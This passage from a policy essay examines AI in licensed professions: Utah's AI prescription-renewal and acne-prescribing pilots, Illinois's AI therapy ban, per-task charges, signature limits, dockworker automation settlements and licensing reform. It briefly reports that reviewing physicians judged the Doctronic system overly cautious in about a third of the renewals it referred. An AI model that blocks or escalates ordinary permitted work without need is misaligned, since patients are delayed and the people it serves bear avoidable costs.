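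Medicine is the licensed profession where a charge on AI would be easiest to collect, because pharmacists won't dispense many drugs without a prescription. Utah is already testing AI that issues prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for one to three years while it tests a product.

In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs that a licensed provider had already prescribed. The system can't renew controlled substances or change a patient's treatment, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Patients pay $4 per renewal. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and about 10% of later ones, the law firm Dinsmore explains in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

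Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still checking every renewal request after seven months. In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system sent the other 28% to a physician, who judged it overly cautious in about a third of those cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

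Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling on the state to suspend the trial at once. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. The state defended its vetting the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and later set up a working group with the board.

The trial continued, and in September 2026 Utah also let Nolla Health's app write first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the last stage, a physician checks a weekly sample. The acne trial ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the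 outlet that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the app needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctors' pay for supervising these systems is designed to shrink as they check a smaller share of renewals. Suppose a physician who earns $150 an hour takes two minutes to check a renewal. That costs $5, more than the $4 the patient pays, so Doctronic probably loses money on every renewal a physician checks. Once physicians check one in ten, the average cost falls to 50 cents per renewal. Utah sends no money to the clinics that used to do this work. Many doctors won't mind, because renewals are often unpaid paperwork, but a clinic that required an office visit for each renewal will lose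 the visit fee.

### Therapy and legal advice at home

Illinois took the opposite approach with therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed people to offer therapy. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar support. The AI may not talk with clients in a therapeutic way, detect their emotions or produce a treatment plan that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

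The law protects therapists from competition by AI but lets them profit from using it as an assistant. If AI saves a therapist three hours of paperwork a week, and the therapist fills them with hour-long sessions at $150 each, the therapist earns an extra $450 a week. The law raises no money that could go to anyone else.

How much income Illinois's ban on AI therapy protects depends on whether people stop using chatbots for comfort, and they can keep using them at home without anyone knowing. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so the makers of general chatbots will argue that it doesn't apply to them. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, doubted that the state could enforce the ban and noted that Nevada has a similar one. A company abroad would be even harder to fine. Utah instead regulates the product, with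 a 2025 law that sets protections for people who use mental health chatbots, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Legal work splits the same way. States restrict who may practice law, but a tenant can ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord. Federal courts require a lawyer's signature on each filing, or the party's own signature if the party has no lawyer. Someone who writes their own complaint with AI can therefore sign it and file it in federal court without a lawyer.

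Lawyers who use AI themselves may also earn less. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the time they actually work, so a contract that once took eight hours and now takes two brings in a quarter as much. Firms can keep more of the saving if they charge a flat fee.

### A charge per task or a required signature

Where a state can't count machines, it can count tasks that pass through a checkpoint, such as a prescription at a pharmacy, a filing at a court or a claim at an insurer. A $2 charge on each prescription renewed by AI would raise $2 million for every million renewals. The state could pay the money to anyone the law named, including clinic staff who never had a license. The charge can't cover private use at home, which doesn't pass through a checkpoint. A tax on tokens would cover some of that use, but it would tax a therapy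 session and a homework question at the same rate.

The other substitute for a permit is a rule that a licensed person must sign what the AI produces. The signer or the signer's employer collects the money. But the rule raises less than it might seem to, because it doesn't limit how much AI can do. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to draft a will and 15 minutes to check one drafted by AI. Lawyers competing for the work would cut the price to roughly the value of those 15 minutes. One lawyer could handle as many wills as 16 did before, so most of the others would lose the work unless demand grew sixteenfold.

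A state could turn the signature into a permit by limiting how many AI tasks each professional may sign for. Rules of this kind already exist for human assistants. Texas, for example, generally lets a physician delegate prescribing to no more than seven nurse practitioners and physician assistants. With a limit on AI tasks, each signer would earn:

Rent per signer = tasks allowed × (price − AI cost − cost of checking)

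Suppose a prescription renewal costs a patient $20 through a clinic, while the AI costs $4 and the doctor's check costs $5. If the state allowed each doctor 2,000 signatures a year, and patients wanted more renewals than doctors were allowed to sign, the price would stay near $20 and each doctor would earn about $22,000 a year in rent. Without the limit, the price would fall to about $9.

This version has some of the advantages of a personal share in robotaxi permits. A doctor can't sell it to a fund or borrow against it, and it ends at retirement. But it pays only doctors who keep practicing, so it gives them the same reason to delay retirement that San Francisco's old medallions gave aging drivers. Patients also pay more than twice what the renewal costs, and the money goes to doctors instead of the office workers who lose their jobs.

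Some signatures are worth paying for because the signer is responsible for mistakes. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes a license for medical AI that would also assign that responsibility. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm in higher-risk work, and the developer would be liable where the AI worked more independently, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*.

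Under a rule that requires a doctor to sign off on an AI's decisions, the fee pays for a service if the doctor checks each decision and answers for it. If the developer is already liable and the doctor rarely finds an error, the fee only compensates the doctor, and a charge per task could provide compensation more openly and to more people.

### What dockworkers won without a license

Most workers whose jobs AI can do have no license. In computer and mathematical jobs, which include programming, about 94% lack one, so giving priority to existing license holders would help few of these workers. The scheme would also do nothing for people who never get hired because of AI. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, cites a study that found declining opportunities for entry-level workers where AI can do the task alone.

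West Coast dockworkers had no government license either, but they won a share of the gains from machines. Union rules set minimum crew sizes, limited the weight of each load and sometimes made workers handle the same cargo twice. In October 1960 the union agreed to give up most of these rules in return for employers' promise to pay $29 million over about five and a half years. Part of the money guaranteed fully registered workers against layoffs and large losses of hours. The rest encouraged older workers to leave. A worker who retired at 65 after 25 years of service received $7,920, more than a typical American family earned in a year. Growing trade kept the docks busy, so the employers never had to pay the guarantee on hours.

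The protection covered only the fully registered workers. Newer and casual workers, who did some of the heaviest jobs, had no guarantee.

East Coast dockworkers won a royalty on shipping containers instead. In 1960 an arbitration panel ruled that employers in New York could use containers if they paid 35 cents to $1 a ton, depending on the ship. The union and employers later extended the royalty to other ports and used much of it for yearly payments to workers. By the employers' count, the royalty came to $211 million in 2011, an average of about $15,500 for each eligible worker.

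The royalty became a permanent part of dockworkers' pay, and eventually most of the people collecting it had started work long after containers arrived. The West Coast money went largely to workers who had been there before the machines. A city that wanted to compensate only displaced drivers would do better to copy the West Coast.

Dockworkers got these deals because their situation resembled that of taxi drivers. Employers could count the tons of cargo handled, and a ship bound for San Francisco couldn't easily unload in another country. The unions controlled who worked on the docks, and the official list of registered workers functioned like a limited set of licenses. Most importantly, a strike could close every port on the coast.

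Programmers and customer service agents have little of this power. Their employers can move the work abroad, and few of these workers belong to a union that could stop it. They could still bargain for severance or retraining when an employer installs AI, but if customers switch to a rival's AI service, the workers have nobody to bargain with.

### Making it easier to enter other occupations

Some economists would respond to automation by removing licenses instead of adding them. The R Street Institute argues that licensing slows displaced workers' moves into growing occupations and that private certification could assure customers of quality. It cites a study of industrial robots that found reducing licensing requirements could offset more than 90% of the harm automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. Timmons, an economist at the Archbridge Institute, warns that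 anxiety about AI makes people want more regulation, which can reinforce the barriers that hold them back.

The robot study's result is plausible in direction and fits the Boston Fed's finding that licensing makes an occupation harder to enter. But the 90% figure is a weak basis for expecting licensing reform to replace compensation. It comes from comparing places with different rules, and places with few licenses may also have cheaper housing or faster-growing employers. It also measures movement up the income ladder, which can recover even if displaced workers never earn their old pay again. Robots mostly displaced factory workers, who could move into jobs that robots couldn't do, whereas AI may also automate work in some of the occupations that licensing reform would open.

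The other reply, which the Supreme Court gave in Dent's case, is that patients can't easily judge a doctor for themselves. A patient may not learn for years that a diagnosis was wrong. A state medical board can take away a bad doctor's right to practice, which a private certifier can't do. Kleiner and Soltas concluded that licensing probably does more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law.

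That still leaves the fees and minimum requirements that keep the most people out. A state could waive its fees for displaced workers, recognize other states' licenses and count relevant experience toward training, without making the final exam easier. People already in those occupations would face more competition and might earn less, so they would probably oppose even these changes.

The length of training matters a great deal to a driver in the invented city. Suppose the driver's next job pays $37,500 a year, down from $50,000, and a year of full-time training would lead to a licensed job at the old pay. The year costs $47,500, including $10,000 in tuition and the rest in lost pay, and the driver needs almost four years in the licensed job to earn that back. If the state safely cut the training and its cost in half, the driver would come out $30,000 further ahead at no cost to the fund.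 That equals more than two years of compensation at $12,500 a year. For someone planning to retire at 65, training would then be worthwhile up to about age 62 instead of 60, but older drivers would still need compensation.
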